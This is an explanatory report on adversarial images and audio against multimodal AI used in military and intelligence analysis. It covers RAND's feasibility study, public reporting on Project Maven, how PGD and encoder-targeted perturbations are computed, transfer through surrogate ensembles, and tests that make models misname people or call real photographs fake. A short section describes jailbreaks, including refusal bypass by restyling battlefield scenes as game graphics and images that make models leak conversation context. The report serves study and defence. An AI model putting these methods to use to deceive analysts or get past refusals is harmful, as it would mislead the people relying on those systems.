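# Adversarial images and audio against multimodal AI in defense and intelligence work

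## How multimodal models read imagery and sound in defense work

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that takes in more than one kind of data, such as text together with photographs, video or recorded speech. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use these models, along with older systems that handle a single kind of data, to search more drone footage, satellite imagery and intercepted communications than their analysts could get through. Nearly all of these systems run on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with internal numbers, called weights, that engineers set by training on examples. Researchers have known since 2013 that a calculated change to an input can make a neural network misread it, even when the change means nothing to a person. In a well-known demonstration, an image-recognition program misidentified a 3D-printed turtle with a specially computed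 pattern as a rifle.

Whether an opponent could fool a military system depends on more than its neural network. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the policy research organization RAND, illustrates the whole chain with a scenario. Blue, the US Department of Defense, wants to find a valuable object that belongs to Red. It has feeds of optical imagery, signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions), and synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms an image by combining radar echoes collected along the sensor's path and works in the dark. AI searches each feed. A fusion program then weighs the detections from all three and judges whether the object is there, and people review the positive detections.

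The scenario assumes that people can look at only a small percentage of the feeds, which is why Blue needs the AI, and that at least one of the three sensors picks up the object in some form. It also assumes that Red knows Blue relies on AI and that every positive detection takes up Blue staff time. Red can therefore try to hide the object from Blue's software or use decoys to swamp the reviewers with false alarms. Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding, partly because they lacked time and resources and partly because their sponsor preferred it. Their conclusions about feasibility do not extend to attacks meant to cause false detections.

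### Detectors, vision-language models and models that take sound

The AI on the optical feed in this scenario is a detector, which takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below the threshold the operator sets. A classifier is simpler and gives one label to the whole image. A detector can return only the classes its makers trained it to recognize. When Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone, none of their three detectors had a class for jeeps, so the team expected the detectors to label it as something broader, such as a car. Researchers mostly treat radar images the same way, as grayscale pictures.

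A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text question, and answers in text. A neural network called an encoder first turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Typically it cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a vector. With squares 14 pixels on a side, an image of 336 by 336 pixels yields 24 rows of 24, or 576 squares. Over many layers, the encoder combines information from the different vectors, so the vector for a patch of gray metal on a road differs from the vector for the same patch on a river. Another small network converts the results into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and question vectors as one sequence and produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from probabilities that it computes from everything before it. Some designs drop the separate encoder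 and pass the squares to the language model with little processing. For video, the software usually samples frames and handles them as a series of images. Software must shrink a satellite scene many thousands of pixels wide, or cut it into tiles, before a VLM can process it.

An audio-language model does the same with sound. A recording is a series of pressure measurements, commonly 16,000 per second. Software usually converts them into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. An encoder turns the grid into vectors, which the language model processes along with a text question. A conventional speech recognizer returns only a transcript, but an audio-language model can also answer questions about the recording, such as which language the speaker uses or whether an engine is running in the background.

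These designs fail in different ways. An attacker can make a detector miss an object, invent one, or give the wrong class, but the operator at least has a score to look at. A VLM can return any sentence, its answer depends on the wording of the question as well as on the picture, and its wrong answers can look much like its right ones because both are fluent. Users can also ask a VLM for boxes, which blurs the line between the two kinds of system. Researchers at the evaluation firm Vals AI did this with battlefield pictures, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

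### What the attacker changes and what the attacker holds

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a model misread it. For an image *x* and a model *f*, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes *f*(*x* + δ) differ from *f*(*x*) without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount ε, called the perturbation budget. Digital images commonly store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 8, a pixel at 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift most viewers would not notice. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong reading, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*, and is harder. In an adversarial patch, the attacker may change pixels by any amount but only inside one area, which produces a visible pattern such as a printed sticker. Studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the attack's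 goal. Each study sets its own goal, so two rates of 80 percent may not be comparable.

How well the attacker can compute δ depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to calculate which way to change each pixel. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Zhang and colleagues use "black-box" more strictly, for an opponent who has no access to the target model and knows neither its design nor its training data. Such an opponent trains or downloads a surrogate, a model to attack in place of the real one (the RAND report calls it a proxy), and hopes that the perturbation will transfer, meaning that it will also fool the target. Zhang and colleagues consider intermediate cases more realistic, such as an opponent who has Blue's training data but must guess the network's design.

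An adversary can get a model's weights in two main ways, legally or by theft. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can run the model on their own machines, and a hostile intelligence service can download them as easily as a university can. An adversary can also steal weights through a network intrusion, an insider, or the capture of equipment that carries the model. One of the defenses that Zhang and colleagues examine starts when Blue, the defender, has credible evidence that someone has stolen its parameters. With an openly released model there is no theft to detect, so the defender has to assume from the first day that opponents have a copy. However, if the military has trained its version further, that version will no longer match the published files exactly.

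An attacker can deliver an altered input to the model digitally or physically. In digital delivery, the attacker sets the values in a file, pixel by pixel or sample by sample. In physical delivery, the attacker changes an object, a scene or a sound, and someone else's sensor records it, with its own angle, distance, lighting and noise. The RAND scenario allows Red only physical delivery. Zhang and colleagues reason that Red would have to break into Blue's network to alter its sensor data as a file, and could then do more destructive things than fool a classifier. That argument is fair for data from Blue's own satellites and drones. It is much weaker for pictures that analysts collect from social media, messaging channels or seized phones, because the opponent can set every pixel before Blue brings the file into its own network. Many of the RAND experiments also use digital delivery and white-box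 access, which the researchers describe as the best case for Red.

### What is public about Maven

The nearest real counterpart to Blue's system is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 to apply AI to drone footage. At the time, operators searched video frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment, according to an April 2026 Newsmax explainer. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and the data company Palantir develops. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026), and defense officials credit it with helping to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. NATO bought the system in 2025 for its operational headquarters in Europe. NATO's version processes data from satellites, radars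 and other sensors, according to *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report by TVN24 that relays Reuters. This is close to RAND's picture of several feeds in one place.

Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of the American system, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that it combines computer vision, which includes detectors, with large language models. In April 2026, the language model was Anthropic's Claude.

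Maven has since changed its AI supplier. After Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk in February 2026 and gave the department six months to stop using its products. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that Maven had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier. Michael also said that some Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. People familiar with the matter gave the BBC a different chronology in an early October report, which MyJoyOnline reprinted as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They said Claude was embedded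 in Maven and the military was still using it the week before the report, after which the Pentagon said it had stopped.

By mid-October the accounts agree that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's AI. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said it had "already been replaced", in an interview covered by Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* adds that he named as successors models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar sells the platform, so his remark that the change did not disturb operations deserves some caution, but he is well placed to know which models it runs. A perturbation computed against last spring's model now has to work on a different one, and on several at once if the operators compare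 answers. But at least one family on the list has public weights, so an attacker can compute perturbations against it directly.

The statements from officials, Palantir and the BBC's sources don't establish which model reads the pixels. The BBC's sources said that analysts use Maven to organize satellite imagery and drone footage, and that the data then went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. "The data" could equally mean the images themselves or the detectors' output, a table of labels, coordinates and times that a language model can handle as text. If the language model reads only the detector's output, an attacker has to fool the detector, and the language model repeats the mistake. If a VLM takes in the image, its encoder also becomes a target, and the range of possible wrong answers is much wider. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco,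 2026) describes Iran's reported use of commercial AI models to find and target US bases, but does not specify whether those models worked from imagery.

AI's role is disputed even in the war's most closely examined strike. On the first day of the campaign against Iran, a US strike hit a school in Minab, next to a military compound, and killed more than a hundred children. Bloomberg reported that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. According to Clubic, Sankar called that inaccurate, thought human error was likely and deferred to the final report. In June the head of Anthropic said he did not know whether Claude had played a part. No one in the dispute has alleged that Iran tampered with an image.

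Tests outside the military do show VLMs reading overhead imagery directly. For Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov built a fictional Ukrainian battlefield as a 3D scene, placed almost 200 camera views in it and asked commercial models to mark targets in the resulting drone pictures. Most of the drone images were synthetic, but another part of the study used real satellite images of Minab. The models usually complied. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, marked at least one target in 78 percent of responses to plain requests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 71 percent. These figures measure willingness to mark targets. Vals did not evaluate targeting accuracy or performance in real US military workflows.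 In the same article, an Anthropic spokesperson similarly said that the test assesses image recognition, not involvement in any real operation.

Two results from the study are still relevant to attacks. When shown the unaltered Minab images and asked for military targets, Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of responses, while OpenAI's three models never marked it. VLMs often misread ordinary overhead imagery, and their errors differ, so a study of altered images needs to report how each model does on the unaltered ones. Jaff and Ozerov also restyled their battlefield scenes to look like game graphics, without computing any gradients. In one test sequence, this lowered Opus 5.5's refusal rate from roughly 90 percent to about 20 percent.

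Less evidence is available on sound. The published lists of Maven's feeds mention video, imagery, maps and reports, but not intercepted speech. Zhang and colleagues quote US military doctrine from 2013 stating that collection systems themselves were taking over more of the processing of signals intelligence, but automated processing can mean anything from sorting radio frequencies to transcribing a call. For their own signals feed, they had to invent a system for exploiting intercepted communications, partly because public voice data exist for experiments and partly to keep the report unclassified. Signals agencies say little about their tools, so the lack of published detail is weak evidence either way about whether audio-language models process intercepted calls today.

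## How a perturbation is computed from a model's weights

Engineers train a model by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the right one. An attacker who holds the weights can run the same process with the roles switched: they leave the weights alone and adjust the image until the loss goes up. For an image *x* with the correct reading *y*, the attacker's problem is to

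maximize *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*

where *L* is the loss, *f* is the model and *i* counts through all the numbers that make up the image. In a targeted attack, they minimize *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *t*) instead, which brings the answer closer to the chosen reading *t*. The limit ε applies to each number separately, so the attacker may change every one of them by the full amount. Researchers like this limit because it is easy to compute with, but it is only a rough guide to what a person would notice. A shift of 8 brightness steps shows up more in a clear sky than in a forest canopy.

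### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to solve this problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about as strong as an attack based on gradients alone can be. It repeats one update:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*))

The attacker starts from the original image or a random point within the budget, runs it through the model and computes the loss. A backward pass through the model then gives the gradient ∇*L*, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if each number in the image increased slightly. An attacker who has the weights needs only one backward pass for the whole image, while the simplest way to get the same information without them is to change each number in turn and query the model again, which takes hundreds of thousands of queries for a single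 step.

The attacker then keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If a number has moved more than ε from its original value or left the valid range of 0 to 255, the clip function resets it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection in the method's name. In the earlier example of a pixel at 120 with a budget of 8, a step of 2 takes the pixel to 122, 124, 126 and 128 if the gradient stays positive, and further steps leave it at 128. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the pixel's value moves back down.

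Mądry and colleagues also tested how much the starting point matters. For each of several images from two standard datasets of tiny pictures, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The loss leveled off after a small number of steps and ended at similar values, even though the altered images were far apart from one another. An attacker can therefore find many perturbations of similar strength without a lucky start. However, these tests used small image classifiers, and attacks that force a VLM to produce a particular sentence can need thousands of steps.

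### Why small changes add up

A budget of 8/255 is about 3 percent of the brightness range, and models tolerate more noise than that in ordinary photographs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why an adversarial perturbation that small can still cause errors.

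Take a color image of 336 by 336 pixels. With three color values per pixel, it holds 338,688 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. The attacker knows the weights, so they raise each number that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lower each number that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only about 0.00003 to the score, but all of them push the same way:

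338,688 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 10.6

If someone instead changes every number by 8/255 but chooses up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift in the score is only √338,688 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 0.02. The aligned change shifts the score 582 times as much, although both altered images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel. If the score feeds a standard yes-or-no classifier, a shift of 10.6 can raise its confidence from 0.7 percent to 99.6 percent, while a shift of 0.02 barely changes it. The gap widens with image size because the aligned shift grows in proportion to the count of numbers, while the random shift grows only with its square root.

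Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his coauthors argued that they are close enough for the same thing to happen. Their evidence was an attack that takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. In their best-known example, it changed a network's label for a picture from "panda," with 57.7 percent confidence, to "gibbon," with 99.3 percent confidence. PGD does better than a single step because it recomputes the gradient as the image changes, and the best direction changes with the image. The example also shows why good performance on noisy or grainy footage is poor evidence that a system will withstand an attack.

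### Choosing what to optimize

An attacker has one obvious loss to use against a classifier, but several against a VLM. The simplest aim is to cause any error. A VLM's probability for a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities it gives each word in turn. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, took a correct caption for each picture and searched for the perturbation that made this caption as unlikely as possible. The attacker does not control what replaces it. In their examples, the model captioned a herd of horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket, and an airliner taking off as an elderly actor watching the Super Bowl.

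An analyst who read that second caption next to the picture would know that something had gone wrong. But if software captions thousands of images and forwards only those whose captions mention aircraft, nobody sees the caption, and the airplane is missing from the results. This kind of attack is therefore enough to hide an object from an automated filter, but much less useful for planting a false belief.

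An attacker can force a model to output a chosen text by searching for the perturbation that makes that text as likely as possible. The attacker can choose the exact wording, but the text's probability depends on the question as well as the image, and the attacker may not know what the analyst will ask. One remedy is to optimize the perturbation over many questions at once. *Image Hijacks* (2023), which forced models to output specific strings, trained its images on a set of different contexts for this purpose.

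The remaining option is to target the encoder's vectors rather than the model's answer. The attacker picks a second image, such as a photograph of an ambulance, and changes the first until its vectors resemble those of the second. The loss is the distance between the two sets of vectors. If the encoder was trained to place pictures close to their captions, the target can also be a piece of text, as in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). The attacker can't dictate the model's exact words, but the perturbation doesn't depend on any particular question, because the model should answer every question as if it were looking at the ambulance. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) tests this by asking the model four separate questions about each altered image, which is a harder test than a single caption.

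### Why the encoder is often enough

The language model works from the encoder's vectors, not the pixels, so an attacker who controls the vectors can give it false information without disrupting the rest of the model. Attacks computed through the whole model also seem to work mainly by changing these vectors. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) optimized perturbations through both the encoder and the language model, then compared the vectors of altered and original images. The average similarity was as low as 0.53, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

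Attacking the encoder also takes much less computation than attacking the full model, and it does not require the resources of a state. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, a study from the French defense company Thales, found that the encoder held between 1.6 and 18 percent of the parameters in four open models. On one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, their encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists run times of roughly 6 to 10 seconds per image for several encoder attacks.

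Developers reuse encoders, which is a problem for defense users. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open VLMs with different language models, both use OpenAI's published image encoder, CLIP. In the standard LLaVA recipe, engineers train the language model and the small network that connects it to the encoder, but leave the encoder unchanged. If a military contractor adapted an open model in the same way, the resulting model would differ from the published one, but its image encoder would be identical to a file that anyone can download.

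Reducing the distance between the encoder's vectors for two images does not guarantee the wrong answer the attacker wants, because images with fairly similar vectors can still get different descriptions. Some VLMs have no separate encoder to attack. The result also depends on how the attacker compares the vectors. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* resizes each target image to the resolution of the source, so that each vector of one has a counterpart at the same position in the other.

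### Patches, reusable perturbations and video

To make a patch, the attacker computes the gradient as before but applies it only inside a chosen area. There is no budget ε, so the clip function only keeps values in the valid range of 0 to 255. In the linear example, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 2 percent of the image. Over a mid-gray background, each of its 7,500 numbers can move by half the brightness range, which shifts the score by 7,500 × 0.001 × 0.5, or about 3.8, compared with 10.6 from changing the whole image slightly. In a VLM, a patch can also affect parts of the picture that it doesn't cover, because the encoder mixes information between squares. If the patch has to work at any position or on any background, the attacker averages the loss over many placements during the optimization.

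An attacker can use the same kind of averaging to compute a perturbation that works on many inputs. They look for a single δ that minimizes the average loss over a large collection of images or recordings, using a different small batch at each step. This takes longer, but the attacker can then add δ to new material, including material they have never seen, without further optimization.

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, did this with sound. They synthesized a spoken command, computed its vectors with the encoder of the open model Qwen2-Audio, and searched for one faint noise that would push the vectors of any recording toward those of the command. They trained the noise on one collection of speech and tested it on 1,000 recordings from each of three others. On average across the three, the model transcribed the command instead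 of the real speech in 72.8 to 92.6 percent of cases, depending on the command. Random noise held to the same strength limit never worked, much as the linear example would predict. They added the noise to audio files, so the results do not cover sound played through the air.

People often give a VLM several images at once, and an opponent who posts pictures online does not know which other pictures an analyst will load with them. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) presents perturbations designed for this situation. Its loss favors perturbations that make correct answers less likely and draw the model's attention from the untouched images to the altered ones, so that a few altered pictures can spoil the answer about the whole set. Another term makes the attack less dependent on the order of the images. The researchers computed the perturbations from the weights of one model to attack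 other models whose weights they did not have.

Video gives the attacker many more numbers to change, but less certainty about which of them the model will read. A 30-second clip at 30 frames per second has 900 frames, and a model might sample only a few dozen. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) notes that a perturbation confined to certain frames can fail against a model that samples others, so its method alters the video frame by frame. The models also pool information over neighboring frames and squares, which dilutes faint noise spread over the whole picture, according to *VidDoS* (2026). An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient through the sampling and pooling and favor changes that survive them. To do this, they must also know the sampling rate and frame size, which the operator sets and which are not part of the weights. *VidDoS* has the unusual goal of tying up the system by making the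 model keep generating text instead of giving its usual short answer.

### White-box results on vision-language models

In the first measurements on this kind of model, in 2023, Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo with budgets of 1/255 and 4/255 and scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with captions written by people. The score on a standard set of photographs fell from 84 to 9.6 with the smaller budget and to 1.7 with the larger one. Correct captions randomly assigned to the wrong pictures score about 3. The attacks could also force the model to output "Please reset your password" for 52 percent of pictures at 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. Forcing a specific text took much more computation than causing an error. At 1/255, its success rate was 12 percent after 100 steps and 83 percent after 5,000.

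Three years later, Malik and colleagues found much the same in LLaVA-1.5, which also dates from 2023 but remains a common test model. Its caption score fell from 121 to 12.9 at 4/255 and to 6.3 at 8/255. Its average accuracy on four sets of questions about images fell from 55 percent to 14 and 12 percent. A stronger attack at 8/255 tried pushing the model away from each of several correct answers and spent extra effort on the images that had resisted the first attack. It lowered the caption score to 1.6 and the accuracy to zero. The model had therefore kept its 12 percent accuracy only because the first attack was weak, so a published success rate is better read as a minimum than as a measure of what a determined opponent could do. In a small targeted test of 25 images, with three target captions each and 10,000 steps per attempt, the attack succeeded nearly every time.

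Zini and colleagues tested newer and more varied models, but with less effort per image. They took 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, paired each with a random second picture as the target, and ran 50 steps through the encoder only. A separate language model judged whether the resulting description matched the target or, in the untargeted test, differed from the original description. Their smallest budget, 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, equals about 13/255, which is larger than the budgets in the other studies. The success rates were:

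| Model | Any error, ε = 0.05 | Chosen target, ε = 0.05 | Chosen target, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision "highly robust" to targeted attacks, which is probably too generous. Any change that fits within a budget of 0.05 also fits within 0.20, so the best possible attack cannot get worse as the budget grows. A success rate that stays around 2 percent while the budget quadruples suggests that the search got stuck. Fifty steps is also very few, given what Schlarmann and Hein found about forced text, although they were attacking through the whole model. The targets were also hard because they were paired at random, so the model might have to mistake a dog in a meadow for a bedside lamp. A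 real opponent would more likely choose a target close to the truth, such as a different type of truck.

The untargeted rates have the opposite problem, because the judge compares two one-sentence descriptions and may count a harmless change of emphasis as a success. Even so, rates above 93 percent on all four models and the collapse that Malik and colleagues measured by other means leave little doubt that an attacker who has the weights and controls the file can make these models misdescribe a picture.

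There is little evidence on military subjects. In one example from Zini and colleagues, Granite-Vision described a picture of a tank as an ambulance, at a budget of 0.05. This single example shows that the error is possible, but the success rates in both studies come from ordinary photographs. Drone and satellite images show objects from above, often only a few pixels across, so the success rates on them could be higher or lower.

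### Misreading an image and bypassing a refusal

Many papers on adversarial images instead study jailbreaks, which get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The method is nearly the same, with a loss that rewards harmful text, but the attacker is the user, who chooses both the picture and the question. Nobody needs to find the picture convincing, so the attacker can do without a perturbation budget. For this reason, *Image Hijacks* treats the unlimited case as the most relevant one for jailbreaks. Schlarmann and Hein studied attacks in which a third party deceives honest users, so the picture has to look normal.

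In a surveillance or intelligence unit, the analyst is an honest user. An opponent gains little if the analyst's model will write offensive text, but a lot if it overlooks a launcher. Success rates from jailbreak studies are therefore weak evidence of whether a model will misread a scene, and Malik and colleagues report the two tests separately. Vals AI saw refusals drop when it restyled battlefield scenes as game graphics. That result belongs with the jailbreaks, because the test was whether the model would mark targets at all.

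Some attacks fall between the two. *Image Hijacks* also trained pictures that make a model leak the context of its conversation. As in a deception, the user is honest and a third party supplies the picture. But the attacker aims to change what the model does, and the model may still describe the scene accurately.

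## Whether a perturbation made on one model fools another

An opponent who wants to fool a system like Maven will often lack the weights of its image model, and then has to make the perturbation on a surrogate model and rely on it to fool the target too. Published success rates for such attacks range from almost zero to 100 percent, depending on the surrogate, the attacker's method and what the attacker wants the target model to do.

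### RAND's test of what an attacker needs to know

Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured how much Red's attack weakens with each piece of information Red lacks. To stand in for Blue's model, they trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of about 60,000 color pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels and showing one of ten things, such as a car, a dog or a ship. The classifier labeled 73 percent of the clean pictures correctly. The team then attacked it with the single-step method of Goodfellow and his coauthors, changing every pixel, under five assumptions about what Red knows.

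When Red had the weights of Blue's network, its attack cut the network's accuracy to 8 percent. In the other four cases, Red had to train a surrogate first. Accuracy fell to 10 percent when Red had Blue's training data and knew the network's design, 16 percent when it had only the data, 15 percent when it knew only the design, and 18 percent when it had neither. In that last case, Red trained a network of the wrong design on pictures it had gathered itself, and the attack was almost as damaging as one with full knowledge. The researchers also blurred Red's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, but this raised Blue's accuracy by only 2 more points.

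The real gap between full knowledge and none may be wider than 10 points. A single step is a weak attack, and an opponent with the weights could have used many steps and probably pushed the accuracy close to zero. Red's guess about the design was also only slightly wrong. The main text of the RAND report gives the two networks 64 and 32 hidden layers, but a note describes a simple three-layer network, so 64 and 32 probably count something else, such as filters. Either way, Red guessed a small network of the same type. The team suspected that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that anyone who trains on similar pictures ends up with nearly the same model.

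The test is therefore good evidence that hiding a model's design and data does not protect it when both sides train models on the same simple task with similar pictures. It is weak evidence of the success rate against a fielded system, where the task is harder, the images are much larger and Red may want to cause one particular error. The RAND team cautioned that results would vary by case and recommended that the Department of Defense run the same kind of test on its production models.

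### Why a perturbation transfers

The linear example from earlier, in which the attacker moved the score by 10.6, helps here too. Suppose that the target is a second linear model, with weights of the same size but with signs that match the first model's only in part. Every number with a matching sign pushes the target's score the way the attacker wants, and every mismatch pushes it back. If a share *p* of the signs match, the target's score moves by

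(2*p* − 1) × 10.6

For two unrelated models, *p* is about one half and the shift is close to zero. At *p* = 0.6 the shift is 2.1, a fifth of the shift on the attacker's own model but still more than 100 times the typical effect of random noise.

A shift of 2.1 causes an error only if the input starts close enough to the decision boundary. In the example, it would raise the yes-no classifier's confidence from 0.7 percent to only about 6 percent. To reach 50 percent, the attacker would need about 73 percent of the signs to match. Distance also explains why untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones. A partial push is often enough to reach the nearest of many wrong answers, while a chosen answer may be much farther away.

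Real models are likely to overlap in this way because their developers train them on similar pictures for similar purposes. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (not the Zhang of the RAND report), Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich looked for direct signs of the overlap. They started from random noise and optimized it until public versions of the CLIP encoder placed it close to the words "Elon Musk is smoking." A figure resembling Musk with a cigarette appeared in the noise, along with legible fragments of the words. When they gave the result to Grok and asked for a new image based on it, Grok produced a realistic picture of Musk smoking.

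The Zurich team concluded that its perturbations carry content that any model will recognize if it processes images enough like CLIP does, rather than exploiting the quirks of one network. A single image that began as pure noise is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the claim fits the team's observation that perturbations strong enough to transfer tend to leave patterns an attentive person can see.

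### Several surrogates and many views

An attacker who has several surrogates can optimize against all of them at once. The Zurich team used the standard form of this, which dates from 2016:

maximize Σ sim(*f*(*x* + δ), *f*(*t*)), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*

The sum runs over the surrogate encoders *f*, *t* is the image or text the attacker wants the model to see, and sim measures how closely two sets of vectors point the same way. A change that affects only one surrogate adds little to the sum, so the optimization favors changes that affect all of them.

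In the linear example, the attacker could use the sign that most of five surrogates agree on. If each surrogate matches the target on 60 percent of the signs and their mismatches are independent, the majority matches on about 68 percent, and the shift grows from 2.1 to 3.9. Surrogates from the same family tend to mismatch the target on the same signs, so a varied set should help more than a large set of similar models.

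Random crops similarly help a perturbation made on a single surrogate fool other models. At each step, the attacker cuts out, shifts or resizes part of the picture before passing it to the encoder. Models cut images into squares of different sizes and shrink them in different ways, so a perturbation that works only at one exact alignment will probably fail on another model. Optimizing over random views filters out such perturbations.

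Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested a different kind of variation, in brightness and color balance. They used five surrogates: three versions of CLIP, a small open VLM and an encoder trained on images alone. On 100 pairs of pictures and six commercial models, adding the variation raised the average success rate from 67.5 percent to 85.5 percent. Their attack also matches parts of the altered picture to parts of the target picture, and removing this step lowered the rate to 69.2 percent. They did not isolate the effect of cropping or vary the number of surrogates.

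More computation helps less reliably than it does when the attacker has the target's weights. The same attack succeeded in 69.5 percent of cases after 100 steps, 85.5 percent after 300, 82.5 percent after 400 and 84.5 percent after 500. The differences among the last three figures may be noise, since there were only 100 pairs. The Zurich team also found that the success rate on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro peaked at 10,000 steps and then slipped. Beyond some point, the optimization presumably starts to fit peculiarities of the surrogate models.

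### Misidentified people and "fake" photographs

The Zurich team used an old method, projected gradient descent on public CLIP encoders, to find out how little an attacker needs. They had no access to the weights or design of the commercial models they attacked. They usually limited the perturbation to 8/255.

In the larger of two tests, the researchers altered portraits of ten public figures. They made nine versions of each portrait, each designed to make the encoders match it to a different one of the other nine people. They then asked four models to name the person in each of the 90 pictures. They left out OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because those models decline to name people in photographs.

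In the other test, they altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 landing and the selection of prisoners at Auschwitz, so that the encoders placed them close to the words "fake news." They asked each model five times whether each photograph was authentic, and a separate model counted how often it called the event fake. The results were:

| Model | Event called fake | Failed to name the real person | Named the chosen person |
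|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not listed | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0% | not listed | not listed |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | declines | declines |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines | declines |

The gap between the last two columns is what we would expect from the linear example. An opponent who only wanted a face recognition tool to miss someone would have succeeded in at least 84 percent of cases, while one who wanted to frame a particular person would have failed about half the time or more. This second, targeted attack almost never worked with a budget of 4/255, but it worked in 56 to 78 percent of cases at 16/255.

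Neither test reports baseline rates for the unaltered pictures, so the results don't show how often the models named these people correctly to begin with. The ten people are very famous, which suggests that the models usually would have, but a model that declined to answer would count as fooled in the untargeted column.

The "fake news" figures have a second problem, which is that the commercial models can sometimes tell that the altered photographs were manipulated. When the Zurich team showed Claude Opus 4.6 a computer-generated portrait of a woman next to a copy altered toward a man, Claude described two different people. Grok and ChatGPT also failed to match the two. But all three correctly identified the manipulated image by its visible noise when asked which one it was. A model that called the Apollo photograph fake may therefore have been reacting partly to the noise rather than to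 the planted idea. A control group of photographs altered toward an unrelated target would separate these explanations. The identity test doesn't have this problem, because noise alone would not lead a model to name the person the attacker chose.

Readable text in the picture makes transfer harder. When the team altered photographs of medicine boxes, they had to raise the perturbation budget to 32/255, and even then the models often mentioned the name printed on the box. An attack on a screenshot of a news article failed on every model when the team altered only the photograph in it. A vehicle number or unit marking might protect an image in the same way, but only if it is large enough to read.

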